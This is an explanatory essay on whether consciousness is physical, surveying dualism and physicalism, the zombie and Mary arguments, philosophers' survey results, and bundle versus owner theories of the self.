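# Is Consciousness a Physical Process or a Separate Thing? The Debate Between Dualism and Physicalism

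## What is being asked, and what answers have been given?

The mind-body problem is the problem of how minds relate to bodies and the rest of the physical world. The main dispute about consciousness is between physicalism and dualism. Physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical or nothing over and above the physical. Dualism is the view that mind and body are both real and fundamentally distinct. Physicalists hold that a toothache is a process in the nervous system, while dualists hold that the ache is something more than that process, though the nervous system may well produce it.

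*The Mind-Body Problem* (Crane, 2025) presents the subject as a dilemma. If the mind is not physical, how does it move the body? If it is physical, how can we explain consciousness? Most contemporary theorists would rather face the problem of consciousness than that of causation. According to *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness* (Mørch, 2023), a significant minority would not, partly because it can seem impossible to describe in physical terms what it is like to see red or to be in pain.

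### The terms

In this debate, a creature is conscious if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that creature. Consciousness in this sense differs from wakefulness, since dreamers have experiences while asleep. It also differs from intelligence, since a newborn presumably feels hunger but cannot solve puzzles.

Philosophers use "substance" in two senses, both different from the everyday sense of a material such as chalk or oil. In the first, a substance is a thing that can exist by itself. A haircut, to use Crane's example, is not a substance in this sense because it cannot exist without the hair. Descartes thought that a mind is one, because he thought it could exist without a body. In the second sense, a substance is a single thing that persists through time, such as an oak. A melody does not qualify, because it is a succession of notes, each gone when the next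 begins. A philosopher can think of the mind as a substance in the second sense but not the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003), for example, the contemporary philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin defends a unitary, immaterial subject of experience without holding that it could exist on its own.

A property is a feature of something, such as an apple's weight or a person's thirst. A process is something that happens in other things or that they do. Digestion, for example, is something the gut does, not a separate object beside it.

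"Physical" is harder to define. Ancient materialists such as Lucretius could say that everything consists of solid atoms moving in a void, but modern physics has no such atoms. Its particles, if there are any, have no extension and do not always have a definite place. Melnyk's *From Materialism to Physicalism* therefore defines the word in terms of physics. In the narrow sense, the physical is whatever must exist if current physics, perhaps modestly extended, is true. (Current physics will probably change, so it may not be the right standard. This difficulty is called Hempel's dilemma.) Elephants and glaciers do not appear in the theories of physics, so physicalists also need a broad sense, in which a thing is physical if it is nothing over and above the narrowly physical. An elephant is physical in this sense because it consists entirely of physical parts. Melnyk's example for properties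 is being poisonous. To be poisonous is just to have some property that sickens whoever swallows the substance, such as containing cyanide or containing strychnine. Being poisonous does not appear in physics, yet it adds nothing to the world beyond the chemistry. A physicalist hopes to explain pain in the same way.

One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ without a difference in the second. The picture in a newspaper photograph supervenes on the dots of ink, because the picture cannot change unless at least one dot does. Physicalists hold that mental facts supervene on physical facts, so that an exact physical duplicate of a person would have to be a mental duplicate too.

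The strength of "cannot" matters here because many dualists agree that, in the actual world, two people with identical brains in identical surroundings would have identical experiences. They attribute this to extra laws of nature that link brains to experiences and that might not have held. Physicalists need the stronger claim that once the physical facts and the laws of physics are in place, nothing more is needed for the experiences to exist. Melnyk doubts that even this kind of supervenience is enough for physicalism, because it is only a correlation across possible situations, and a strict correlation could also hold between bodies and Cartesian souls.

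### Three questions and four positions

"Is consciousness a physical process or a separate thing?" combines two independent questions, whether consciousness is a thing or a process and whether it is physical. Someone can hold, for example, that experience is a stream of non-physical events with no lasting self behind it. A further question is whether something other than living brain tissue could be conscious. A child can add with beads or a pencil, but only iron and its alloys rust, and experience might be more like adding or more like rusting. Physicalists disagree about this. Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causal role, tend to say that the material does not matter, while other physicalists think that the biology is essential. Dualists can also take either position, since the extra laws they believe in might link experience to a kind of organisation or to a kind of tissue.

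Crossing the question of thing or process with the question of the physical gives four positions.

| | A thing | A process, stream or set of properties |
|---|---|---|
| Nonphysical | A soul or mind that could exist without a body: Plato, Descartes | Momentary mental events with no self behind them: Abhidharma Buddhists. Nonphysical properties of a person or brain: Jackson (1982), Chalmers (1996), Kim (2005) |
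| Physical | A material soul, or the person as a brain or living organism: Epicurus, and philosophers today who take a person to be an animal | A process in the brain: Place (1956), Smart (1959) |

The table's columns are not strictly exclusive. Someone who thinks a person is an organism will normally add that the organism's experiences are processes in it, and Descartes thought of particular thoughts as modifications of a thinking thing. The table groups people by what they think a mind fundamentally is. It leaves out Aristotle, who held that the soul is the form that organises a living body's matter, and is neither a separate thing nor simply more matter.

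The early Buddhist Abhidharma texts replace the enduring soul of other Indian schools with a bundle of fleeting events, or *dharmas*. But some *dharmas* appear to be fundamentally mental and others fundamentally physical, so the theory is still a form of dualism.

Property dualism is the modern view that experience involves nonphysical properties, whether or not nonphysical things exist. This is a stronger claim than saying that psychological words can't be translated into the language of physics, which many physicalists accept. They compare such words to "hurricane", which has no equivalent phrase in physics because hurricanes vary so much in their physical detail, though every hurricane is entirely air and water in motion. A property dualist thinks that pain involves a feature that a complete physical inventory would omit.

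Some philosophers have changed their views. Frank Jackson had given up property dualism for physicalism by 2003. David Chalmers, who had meant the term "property dualism" to leave open whether there are nonphysical substances, has since expressed a preference for substance dualism, the view that the mind is a nonphysical thing distinct from the body.

### What causes what

Dualists also disagree about causation. Suppose someone stubs a toe, feels pain and hops. Interactionists such as Descartes hold that mind and body each cause changes in the other, so the injury causes the pain and the pain helps cause the hop. Epiphenomenalists hold that physical events cause experiences but experiences cause nothing physical. On their view, the injury causes both the pain and, through the nerves, the hop, but the pain doesn't help cause the hop. The biologist Thomas Huxley popularized this view in the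 nineteenth century, drawing partly on observations of reflexes in frogs. Parallelists deny that there is causation in either direction. They think the pain and the hop match like two clocks that keep the same time. Since that would otherwise be a bizarre coincidence, the view has appealed mainly to those who, like Leibniz, believe that God arranged the harmony in advance.

### From Descartes to the identity theory

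Both sides of the dispute are ancient. The Upanishads (about 700–500 BCE) describe an imperishable soul that passes from body to body, and Plato argued for something similar in Greece. India also had a materialist school, Carvaka, and in Greece Epicurus taught that the soul is made of atoms that scatter at death.

In the seventeenth century, Descartes combined dualism with a new science that treated the physical world as a mechanism. Earlier Western philosophers had mostly based the case for an immaterial mind on the intellect, but Descartes based it on consciousness, in which he included sensation as well as thought. He held that mind and body are distinct substances, with mind characterised by thought and body by extension in space. But if bodies move mechanically, a mind that moves one looks like an exception to the rules, and Elisabeth of Bohemia, who corresponded with Descartes, asked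 how mind and body could interact.

The theory still lasted for three centuries. In 1949 the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle called it the "official doctrine" of philosophers, psychologists and religious teachers, though it had by then met resistance for decades. In *The Concept of Mind*, he argued that Cartesians make a category mistake, like a visitor who tours the colleges and libraries of a university and then asks where the university is. For Ryle, talk about someone's mind is largely talk about what that person does and is disposed to do, not about a hidden inner thing.

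Explaining mental states as dispositions to behave works better for some states than for others. To say that a woman knows French may well be to say what she can do. To say that she has a headache seems to report something happening now, whether or not she shows it. U. T. Place, writing in 1956, accepted a dispositional account of states such as knowing and believing, but argued that it leaves out experiences. He proposed that experiences are brain processes in the sense that lightning is an electrical discharge. Nobody could discover what lightning is by thinking about the word, and people talked about lightning for thousands of years without knowing anything about electricity. So the fact that "headache" does not mean anything about neurons is no evidence that a headache is something other than neural activity.

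Place also thought the proposal looked absurd because people mistakenly treat reports of experiences as descriptions of objects on an inner screen. A person who stares at a bright light may afterwards see a green patch, though nothing in their brain is green. On Place's account, someone who reports a green after-image is describing an experience of the kind people normally have when they look at something green, and such an experience need not itself be green.

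J. J. C. Smart took up the identity theory in 1959 and defended it on grounds of simplicity. He argued that if sensations were something over and above brain processes, there would have to be a large number of basic laws linking the two, and these laws would be isolated from the rest of science and explain nothing else. If sensations are brain processes, no such laws are needed. This argument has force only if the identity theory can account for everything that dualism accounts for, which dualists deny.

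The identity theory also simplifies causation. If the pain is the brain event that sets the leg moving, then the pain causes the hop, and there is no need to explain how a separate mind could move a body. The philosopher David Papineau thinks this is largely why physicalism rose when it did. In his view, there was clear evidence by the 1950s and 1960s that physical causes are enough to produce what happens even inside living bodies.

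In its original form, the theory identified each type of mental state with a type of brain state. Hilary Putnam soon objected that creatures with very different nervous systems probably share mental states such as pain. Some physicalists retreated to the claim that each particular pain is some physical event or other, and many became functionalists. Dualism still had defenders after 1950, including the neuroscientists Charles Sherrington, Wilder Penfield and John Eccles. Towards the end of the century, Jackson, Chalmers and Jaegwon Kim led mainstream philosophers to take property dualism seriously again.

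### Who believes what now

The best figures on philosophers' views come from Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. They invited 7,685 academic philosophers to take an online survey in October and November 2020, and 1,785 (23 percent) completed it. One question was "Consciousness: dualism, eliminativism, functionalism, identity theory, or panpsychism?" (Eliminativists deny that consciousness exists, at least as people ordinarily conceive of it, and panpsychists hold that matter in general has some primitive form of it.) Of the 1,020 who answered, 22 percent accepted or leaned towards dualism, 33 percent functionalism, 13 percent the identity theory, 4.5 percent eliminativism and 7.5 percent panpsychism.

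The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the result as 51 percent for physicalism, 22 for dualism and 8 for panpsychism. "Physicalism" was not an option in that question, and the 51 percent is the sum of the shares for functionalism, the identity theory and eliminativism. Some respondents endorsed more than one answer, and counting only those who picked a single option lowers the total to about 45 percent. But a separate question on the mind in general did offer physicalism by name, and PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives it 51.9 percent, against 32.1 percent for non-physicalism, among 1,733 respondents. It is therefore fair to say that about half of respondents favor physicalism.

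The sample is skewed. About 300 respondents were assigned the consciousness question, and the rest had volunteered for extra questions. Four in five respondents described themselves as analytic philosophers, and outside the main English-speaking countries the target group included only people who publish in English.

*Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience* (Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer survey of 2,657 neuroscientists, conducted in spring 2025. Of these, 63.6 percent agreed that all human mental activity is reducible to the functioning of the brain, but 36.7 percent agreed that a human being consists of two realities, one physical and one mental, which somehow interact. Respondents rated five such statements separately and on average agreed with about two, so many must have endorsed views that philosophers regard as incompatible. The response rate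 was 1.39 percent, and Navarro-Peña and colleagues suspect that people already interested in the problem were more likely to reply. The results are better evidence that neuroscientists have no settled doctrine than of how many are dualists.

Opinion is more evenly spread on whether the material matters. In the philosophers' survey, 39 percent thought that some future AI systems would be conscious, 27 percent thought not, and the rest were undecided or gave other answers. Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues surveyed 166 consciousness researchers in 2018 and 2019 for *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state*, and a majority believed that machines could have consciousness. Some prominent theorists have since taken the opposite view, including Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi, who judge in a *Nature* article discussed in Fleming's *Unconscious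 by default* (2026) that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes.

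## Can thought experiments show that experience is not physical?

Dualists think the identity theory leaves out experience itself. Their best-known arguments for this are thought experiments: Descartes's argument that he could exist without a body (1641), Jackson's story of a scientist who has never seen colour (1982), and the zombie argument, which Chalmers set out most fully in 1996. Each starts from something a person can find out by reflection and ends with a claim about what minds are. Most of the dispute is over whether that inference is justified.

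### The arguments

Descartes gives his argument in the sixth of his *Meditations*, having found that he can doubt whether he has a body but not whether he thinks. In modern form it runs:

1. Descartes can clearly and distinctly conceive of himself existing, and thinking, without any body.
2. Whatever he can clearly and distinctly conceive is possible, because God could bring it about.
3. So Descartes could exist without any body.
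4. Nothing can exist without itself, so if Descartes were his body or a part of it, he could not exist without any body.
5. So Descartes is not his body or any part of it.

Descartes needs to claim only that he could exist without a body, not that he ever will. But the claim must be about him, because a physicalist can accept that bodiless minds exist in some other possible world, as long as the minds in this one are physical.

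A zombie, in philosophy, is an imagined exact physical duplicate of a conscious person that has no experience. It behaves just as the person does, and would even write books about consciousness, since the same events take place in its brain. Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, uses P for the complete truth about the world's microphysics and Q for some truth about experience, for example that someone is conscious. The simplest version of his argument is:

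1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If that is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

Almost no one believes that zombies exist. The argument depends on whether they could have existed if the laws linking brains to experiences had not held. Premise 3 is fairly uncontroversial, and a metaphor from Saul Kripke shows why. If God had just finished making the physical universe, a physicalist would have to say that he had no more work to do to provide for consciousness.

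Jackson's scientist is Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room with a black-and-white television. She specialises in the neurophysiology of vision and has learned everything physical about it, including which wavelengths reach the eye from a clear sky and how the brain then gets the speaker to say "the sky is blue". One day she leaves the room and sees colours for herself. It seemed obvious to Jackson that she would learn something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* gives the argument in this form:

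1. Before her release, Mary knows all the physical facts about human colour vision.
2. There are some facts about human colour vision that she does not know before her release.
3. So there are nonphysical facts about human colour vision.

"Physical" is very broad here. Mary knows the biology, the causal role of every state, and the results of every psychological experiment, as long as the reports avoid words for how experiences feel. C. D. Broad had used a similar idea in 1925, when he imagined an archangel who could perceive the structure of an ammonia molecule and do any calculation, but could not predict what ammonia smells like. Mary's situation also has a partial real-life parallel in the psychologist Knut Nordby, a specialist in colour vision who saw no colours at all.

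Only Descartes's argument, if it works, shows that a nonphysical thing exists. It concludes that he could exist without anything physical, which would make him a substance, meaning something that can exist by itself. The zombie argument describes a body that is physically complete but has no experience. This would show that experience is something extra, but not that it could exist on its own. Experience might be a nonphysical feature of a brain that can't exist without the brain, as a haircut can't exist without hair. Likewise, Mary learns that seeing red has a certain quality, which doesn't show that she has a soul. Someone can therefore accept both modern arguments and be a property dualist who does not believe in souls.

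### From the conceivable to the possible

Antoine Arnauld immediately objected to Descartes's second premise. A beginner in geometry can be certain that a triangle has a right angle and still doubt that the square on its longest side equals the sum of the squares on the other two sides. It does not follow that God could make a right-angled triangle that breaks this rule. The beginner doubts it because he has not thought hard enough, and Descartes may have made the same mistake.

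Chalmers responds by raising the standard for conceivability. He counts a hypothesis as conceivable only if even a perfect reasoner could not rule it out *a priori*, that is, by reasoning alone. Someone who doesn't know the proof can suppose that pi is a ratio of two whole numbers, but a perfect reasoner could rule this out, so pi is not a counterexample to the step from conceivable to possible. The higher standard makes that step safer, but it also makes it harder to be sure that zombies are conceivable, since none of us is a perfect reasoner.

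Water is a more difficult case, because chemists had to discover that it is H2O and could not have worked this out by reasoning alone. Even a perfect reasoner who knew no chemistry could therefore conceive of water not being H2O. Kripke argued in 1970 that this is nonetheless impossible. We use "water" for the stuff in our seas and rivers, whatever that turns out to be, and we keep using it for that same stuff when we talk about how things might have been. If the seas had contained some other clear, drinkable liquid, which philosophers call XYZ, that liquid would have looked like water but would not have been water. That water is H2O is thus a necessary truth that people can know only by observation. Kripke thought the same of "heat is the motion of molecules" and "the morning star is the evening star" (both stars are Venus).

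Physicalists soon saw that this could help their case. If pain is a certain brain process in the way that water is H2O, then pain without that process is conceivable but impossible, and being able to conceive of zombies does not refute physicalism.

Kripke did not think the comparison with water held. When people seem to imagine water that is not H2O, they are imagining a possible liquid that resembles water and misdescribing it as water. To treat pain the same way, a physicalist would have to say that people who seem to imagine pain without the brain process are really imagining something that merely feels like pain. But anything that feels like pain is pain, so this explanation does not seem to work.

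Chalmers built a theory of meaning, two-dimensional semantics, around this difference. On his account a term has two intensions, or rules for what it picks out in a possible situation. The primary intension gives what the term picks out if we suppose the situation is our own. The secondary intension gives what it picks out if we treat the situation as a way things might have been, while holding fixed what we know about how they actually are.

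| Term and imagined situation | Primary intension picks out | Secondary intension picks out |
|---|---|---|
| "Water", where XYZ fills the seas | XYZ | Only H2O, if there is any |
| "Pain", where creatures hurt without the brain process found in humans | The hurting | The hurting |

If we learned that the liquid in our own seas was XYZ, we would conclude that water is XYZ. So there is a possible situation that matches the thought that water is not H2O, though we should not describe it that way once we know the chemistry. Chalmers's principle is that whenever a perfect reasoner could not rule something out, there is a possible world that would make it true if that world were ours. The examples of water and Venus fit this principle. And because the two intensions of "pain" or "conscious" coincide, a world that would make "nobody is conscious" true if it were ours is a world without consciousness.

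There is one complication. Words such as "mass" may behave more like "water" than like "pain". Physics says what mass does, for instance that it resists acceleration, and something else might have done the same job. The zombie world might therefore match ours in everything that physics describes and differ in whatever lies underneath. Chalmers therefore states the full argument with a more cautious conclusion:

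1. P without Q is conceivable.
2. If it is conceivable, some possible world would make P true and Q false if that world were our own.
3. If there is such a world, then either P could have been true without Q, or Russellian monism is true.
4. If P could have been true without Q, physicalism is false.
5. So either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

Russellian monism is the view that experience depends on the inner nature of matter, which physics does not describe. The philosopher Philip Goff considers this a weakness in the zombie argument. He has proposed an argument closer to Descartes's, based on the conceivability of ghosts, which are subjects of experience with no physical nature. Anyone who doubts that zombies are conceivable will probably doubt that ghosts are too.

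Chalmers points out that physicalists who grant that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible must treat the tie between brain and experience as a much stranger necessity than the tie between water and H2O. No possible world would match, even loosely, what people imagine when they imagine zombies. He calls this a strong necessity, and goes through fifteen objections and suggested examples without finding a clear case of one. He thinks the most serious come from higher mathematics and from God. If God exists in every possible world but no reasoning can prove it, then a world without God is conceivable but impossible. Chalmers answers that a God whose existence nobody could prove by reasoning would exist only contingently. This answer partly relies on the principle under dispute, so it will not persuade a theist who already believes that God exists necessarily but unprovably.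 Still, the search is a problem for physicalists, because they appear to need an exception to the link between conceivability and possibility that is found almost nowhere else.

### Can anyone really conceive of a zombie?

Some physicalists avoid this problem by rejecting the first premise. Daniel Dennett thinks that people who claim to conceive of zombies have not imagined them in full detail. He holds that consciousness is a large collection of capacities for handling information, so anyone who imagined a creature with all of them would have imagined a conscious creature. A functionalist who takes "conscious" to *mean* having states with certain causal roles can say that a zombie is a contradiction in terms, like a married bachelor.

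Chalmers's reply to both is that physics describes only structure and change, meaning what is where and what leads to what. Someone could therefore reason from P to Q only if words for experience were words for structure or function, and he thinks they plainly are not. Daniel Stoljar, who works on the definition of the physical, objects more modestly that we do not know all the physical facts, and so are in a poor position to say what would follow from them. Eighteenth-century chemists might have felt just as sure that no arrangement of particles could make a living thing. Chalmers can answer that new physics would only describe more structure, unless it uncovered the inner nature of matter, which would be Russellian monism again.

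Robert Kirk used zombies to argue against physicalism in 1974 but later came to think that the idea of them is incoherent. *Robert Kirk's Attempted Intellectual Filicide* (Sepetyi, 2021) describes how Kirk starts with a zombie world, which defenders say is conceivable, and transforms it step by step into a world whose description is arguably incoherent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*, the problem arises when experiences are added to a world where physical causes already produce every effect. Those experiences would have no effects, so Kirk argues that nobody could attend to them, compare them or remember them, yet people do all of these things with their experiences. Chalmers replies that we are directly acquainted with our experiences, whether or not they cause anything. He also denies that only people who think experience has no effects can conceive of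 zombies. Someone who believes, like Descartes, that the soul acts on the body can also conceive of a soulless duplicate, with gaps in its workings where the soul used to act.

Katalin Balog, a physicalist, objects that if zombies are possible, zombie philosophers could present the zombie argument word for word. Physicalism is true in their world, so their argument must contain a mistake, and ours presumably contains the same one. Chalmers replies that the argument has an unstated premise, that someone is conscious, which is true in our world but false in theirs. This seems a fair answer, though a physicalist may find it odd that a creature with a brain identical to ours could be so wrong about whether it is conscious.

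Another version of the argument leaves out zombies and requires only that we can conceive of a physical duplicate whose experience differs for a moment, say by a slightly different shade of blue at the edge of the visual field. Objections that depend on the peculiarities of zombies do not apply to this version. Dennett's objection does, because he would say that there can be no difference in experience without a difference in capacities.

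### A physical creature that is conscious

A different line of attack leaves the first premise alone and copies it. Frankish (2007), in *The anti-zombie argument*, asks the reader to conceive of an anti-zombie, which is an exact physical duplicate of a person, with no nonphysical properties whatever, and with exactly that person's experiences. He then argues:

1. Anti-zombies are conceivable.
2. If they are conceivable, they are possible.
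3. If they are possible, consciousness is physical.
4. So consciousness is physical.

The third premise may need explaining. In the anti-zombie world, the physical facts are sufficient for consciousness, and this doesn't depend on an extra law. If that is so, they must also be sufficient in our world, because it has the same physical facts.

The zombie and anti-zombie arguments cannot both be sound. In a world that matches ours physically and contains nothing else, people are either conscious or not. If they are conscious, zombies are impossible, and if they are not, anti-zombies are impossible. Anyone who thinks that whatever is conceivable is possible must therefore say that one of these creatures is inconceivable, and defenders of the zombie argument have to show that it is the anti-zombie.

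Chalmers had already discussed a similar argument, which starts from the conceivability of physicalism itself. He replied that physicalism may be hard to rule out at first sight, but that many people find it very hard to imagine that consciousness is a physical process. He would not use this as a premise against physicalism, and he thinks physicalists should not use the opposite claim either. Frankish sees no reason to accept this restriction if arguments from the conceivability of zombies are still allowed. He also doesn't think it matters how hard something is to imagine. It is much harder to imagine that Ronald Reagan and Freddie Mercury were the same person than that they were two people, but reasoning alone cannot rule out either.

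Dualists could look for another proof that anti-zombies are incoherent. They might say, for instance, that nobody can conceive of experience existing wholly in virtue of physical facts, and that this is good evidence that it doesn't. Frankish points out that such a proof would refute physicalism on its own, making the zombie argument unnecessary. The anti-zombie argument gives no reason to think that dualism is false, and he presents the result as a stand-off. The zombie argument can then persuade only people who already have some other reason to deny that a purely physical creature could be conscious.

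Most physicalists who like the mirror argument conclude that conceivability does not guarantee possibility. In *The Conceivability of Shombies*, Richard Brown, who calls his conscious physical creatures shombies, is willing to grant that it does, but he still finds the zombie argument inconclusive.

### What Mary learns

Mary's story does not mention possible worlds, so physicalists need a separate answer to it. Dennett replies that she learns nothing. With complete physical knowledge, he argues, she would already know how red things would strike her, and would spot the trick if someone showed her a blue banana. In a survey by Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner (2022), however, 82 percent of respondents said that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red. Even if she did spot the trick, she might do so by first having the experience and then matching it with what she had read,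 in which case she would still have learned something.

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argued that Mary gains the ability to imagine red, remember it and recognise it on sight, but doesn't learn a new fact. This view is known as the ability hypothesis. A person can read everything about swimming without being able to swim, and no one infers that there are nonphysical facts about swimming. Lewis preferred the ability hypothesis because he thought it explained everything the rival view explains without contradicting physicalism.

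However, it seems possible to have these abilities without knowing what an experience is like, and to know what it is like without having them. Earl Conee describes a woman, Martha, who is very good at picturing shades between ones she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but she hears that it lies midway between burgundy and fire red. She can now imagine it whenever she wants, but she does not know what it is like until she does. Conversely, someone who cannot imagine colours would know what green is like while staring at a lawn. The abilities also seem to result from the knowledge. According to *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten*, people can recognise an experience of red because they know what it is like, so listing the abilities leaves open the original question of whether that knowledge is knowledge of a fact. Conee himself proposes that Mary becomes acquainted with a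 quality she already knew all about, much as one might meet a person after reading their biography. Defenders of the knowledge argument reply that, by becoming acquainted with the quality, she learns a further fact about the experiences that have it.

Most physicalists who discuss the case now concede that Mary gains factual knowledge, but they deny that the fact is new to her. Suppose that John is in Amsterdam and has lost his memory. He may know from a newspaper that John is in Amsterdam without knowing that *he* is. When his memory returns, he learns something, but there is no extra fact about where he is. Likewise, Mary may have known about a property of experiences under a scientific concept, and now know about the same property under a new concept, called a phenomenal concept, which she could acquire only by having the experience.

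The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin separates the two stages. Her character Marianna leaves the black-and-white room for a house full of oddly coloured furniture and abstract paintings. She now has concepts of red, blue and yellow as they look to her, but she has not seen the sky and can wonder which of these colours other people see when they look up. In this version, she first acquires the concepts, then gains the disputed knowledge when she applies them to other people's experience.

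The same idea offers a reply to the zombie argument, known as the phenomenal concept strategy. If the scientific concept and the phenomenal concept have nothing in common, no one can reason from one to the other, even when both refer to the same brain process. The brain process will then always seem conceivable without the experience. Physicalists who use this strategy hope to explain in physical terms why experience seems more than physical.

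Accounts of phenomenal concepts vary. Brian Loar compared them to the concept formed by someone who knows nothing about cactuses but, on seeing a certain kind again, recognizes it as "one of those." Such a concept picks out its object by recognition. David Papineau once proposed that phenomenal concepts work like quotation marks, so that thinking about the experience of red involves having or recreating that experience inside the thought. This would explain why Mary cannot form the concept in her room.

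Dualists have a general objection to all of this. When people are surprised to learn that two names refer to one thing, the names usually pick it out by different properties. "The morning star" picks out Venus by its appearing in the morning, and "the evening star" by its appearing in the evening. If "red experience" and a neuroscientific description also pick out one thing by two properties, the one that involves how it feels again seems nonphysical. Loar replies that phenomenal concepts refer directly to their objects, without using any such property. Chalmers objects that this removes the only explanation we had of how two such different concepts could refer to the same thing. He makes a similar objection to Christopher Hill, who says that people imagine brains and experiences with separate mental faculties. People may well imagine colours and shapes with separate faculties too, and no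 one takes this to show that red squares are impossible.

Part of the disagreement is about introspection. Goff argues that if having an experience reveals its essential nature, then Mary learns the nature of red experiences, which a physicalist must say she already knew. Physicalists think introspection reveals only that something is happening and how it feels, and that science has to find out what it is. Neither side has an obvious way to prove its claim without assuming its conclusion.

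### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, calls this strategy perhaps the most attractive one open to a physicalist, but argues that no version can work. In every version, human beings have some special psychological feature, such as recognitional concepts. This feature must explain our peculiar situation with regard to consciousness and must itself have a physical explanation. Chalmers then asks whether we can conceive of a physical duplicate of a human being that lacks the feature.

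If we can conceive of zombies without the feature, then it is as hard to explain physically as consciousness, and appealing to it does not solve the puzzle. If we can't, then zombies must have the feature too. But zombies are not in our situation, because we know that we are conscious and know what red looks like, while a zombie that says so is mistaken. Since a creature can have the feature without being in our situation, the feature does not explain our situation.

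Papineau accepts the dilemma, and physicalists can respond on each side of it. Suppose we describe the special feature in terms of experience, say as having thoughts that contain experiences. Then we can conceive of duplicates that lack it, because we can conceive of duplicates without experiences. The strategy predicts this. A physicalist who says that our concepts make brain and experience seem separable should expect them to seem separable wherever the concept of experience comes in, including in a description of the concepts themselves. The reply seems good, but it shows only that a physicalist can hold the position without contradiction. It does not give the explanation that the strategy first seemed to offer, one that would satisfy somebody who did not already believe that experience is physical.

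Murillo-Lara criticizes the zombie side of the dilemma, arguing that Chalmers is wrong about why zombies are not in our situation and that the reason is that they lack a kind of mental state we have. If a creature must share all our mental states to be in our situation, then zombies are not in it whatever their concepts are like, and this is not evidence that our concepts leave our situation unexplained. Chalmers could respond that the missing mental states then explain part of our situation, and that those states are exactly what physicalists have to account for.

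### Jackson's change of mind and recent replies

In 1982, Jackson accepted that the nonphysical qualities he was arguing for have no physical effects. By 1995 he had decided that this could not be right, because no one could know about qualities that have no effects, and his argument depends on Mary coming to know about them. He therefore concluded that the argument must contain a mistake before he had worked out what the mistake was. His reasoning does not work against dualists who think that experiences affect the brain, or against those who think we can know about experiences without being affected by them.

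In papers from 2003 and 2007, Jackson explained where he thought the argument went wrong. He now held that to have an experience is to represent the world as being a certain way. When someone hallucinates a red patch, nothing red need be present in the room or in the head. The experience represents something as red, just as a story can describe a dragon that doesn't exist. If physical science can explain both the properties represented and the act of representing them, there is no nonphysical quality left for Mary to discover. Jackson allows that experience represents things in a distinctive way, unlike belief, and claims that physical science can explain this too. The philosopher Torin Alter doubts it. Mary could believe that a tomato was red while she was still in her room, and the argument was about how that belief differs from seeing the tomato.

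The most interesting recent replies reconsider the premise that Mary knows all the physical facts. Moran (2023) applies the distinction between the narrow and broad senses of "physical" to facts. He proposes that what it is like to see red is a broadly physical fact, which Mary can learn only by leaving the room. Her lessons would then have covered everything that can be taught in the vocabulary of science, but left out some physical facts. An older version of this reply raised the question of what "physical" could mean if it covers facts that no science can state. Moran answers that these facts are physical because they depend wholly on other physical facts. Nida-Rümelin and Donnchadh O'Conaill question whether such dependence is enough to make a fact physical.

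Alter's *The Matter of Consciousness*, also from 2023, defends the knowledge argument by saying more exactly what Mary learns in her room. On one prominent account, physical knowledge is knowledge of structure, which can be stated entirely in terms of logic, mathematics, laws of nature and perhaps space and time. Mary can know all of it and still not know what red looks like. Moran could agree with this. They disagree about whether a fact can depend wholly on structure even though nobody, however clever, could deduce it from that structure. Alter does not treat dualism as the only alternative, and he argues from Mary's case to Russellian monism.

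## Is there a thing that has experiences, or only the experiences?

Even if the zombie and knowledge arguments work, they leave open whether experiences belong to somebody who exists over and above them. Ordinary language suggests that they do, since a pain seems to need a sufferer much as a dent needs something dented. Philosophers who deny this think a mind is a stream or collection of mental events with no further owner. Both camps include physicalists and dualists. The two camps mostly disagree about substance in the second sense, a single thing that persists through time, whether or not it could exist alone.

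### Minds as bundles

The Abhidharma Buddhists held a version of the view that there are experiences but no self that has them, and David Hume gave it its best-known Western form in 1739. When Hume looked inward for himself, he found only particular perceptions, such as heat or cold, love or hatred, and never a self that had them. He concluded that a mind is a bundle of perceptions in rapid succession. He compared it to a theatre where perceptions come and go, but warned readers not to think of the mind as a place that contains them.

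The bundle theory has to explain what ties a person's experiences together. If two people sit in the same room, something must make the first person's headache belong with their own view of the window and not with the other person's. Hume came to doubt that he could say what it was. He held that all our perceptions are separate existences, and that the mind never perceives a real connection between separate existences. In an appendix, he wrote that he could neither reconcile these two principles nor give either up. Scholars still disagree about exactly what worried him.

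Later bundle theorists, such as Derek Parfit and Barry Dainton, drop the second principle. They say that co-consciousness unites experiences at a given moment. This is the relation between, say, the sight of a violinist and the sound of the violin when they occur together in one experience. We are aware of this relation, so Hume was wrong that we never perceive a connection. Parfit thought that memory, intention and character link experiences over time. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he compared a person to a nation. A nation exists, but its existence just consists in people living together in certain ways on a territory, and we don't think there is a further entity beyond them.

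In his 1904 essay "Does 'Consciousness' Exist?", William James denied that the word "consciousness" stands for an entity and insisted that it stands for a function, that of knowing. His example is a reader sitting in a room. The room is part of the history of a house, which includes the carpenters' work, and part of the reader's biography, which includes walking in and later remembering the room. James thought that the same piece of experience occurs in both histories, and that we call it a room when we follow the first and a perception when we follow the second. Being conscious of the room consists in that piece of experience having the right relations to the rest of the biography, so we don't need to add an inner stuff called consciousness. This does not make James a physicalist, because he thought that this "pure experience" was in itself neither mental nor physical.

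James's proposal still needs an account of what makes a series of experiences one person's biography. He had offered one in 1890, when he suggested that each passing thought claims earlier thoughts as its own, without any separate owner of the series. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is still debatable whether this improves on Hume or only restates the puzzle.

### The case for an owner

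The Nyaya school, which argued with Buddhists in India for centuries, used recognition to argue for a self. Someone who sees a mango and later touches it in the dark can recognize it as the thing they saw. Because neither sense can do both, the school argued that a single self must have seen and touched the mango. Buddhists answered that the earlier experience can cause a later one that carries its trace, much as one lamp lights another, without anything passing between them.

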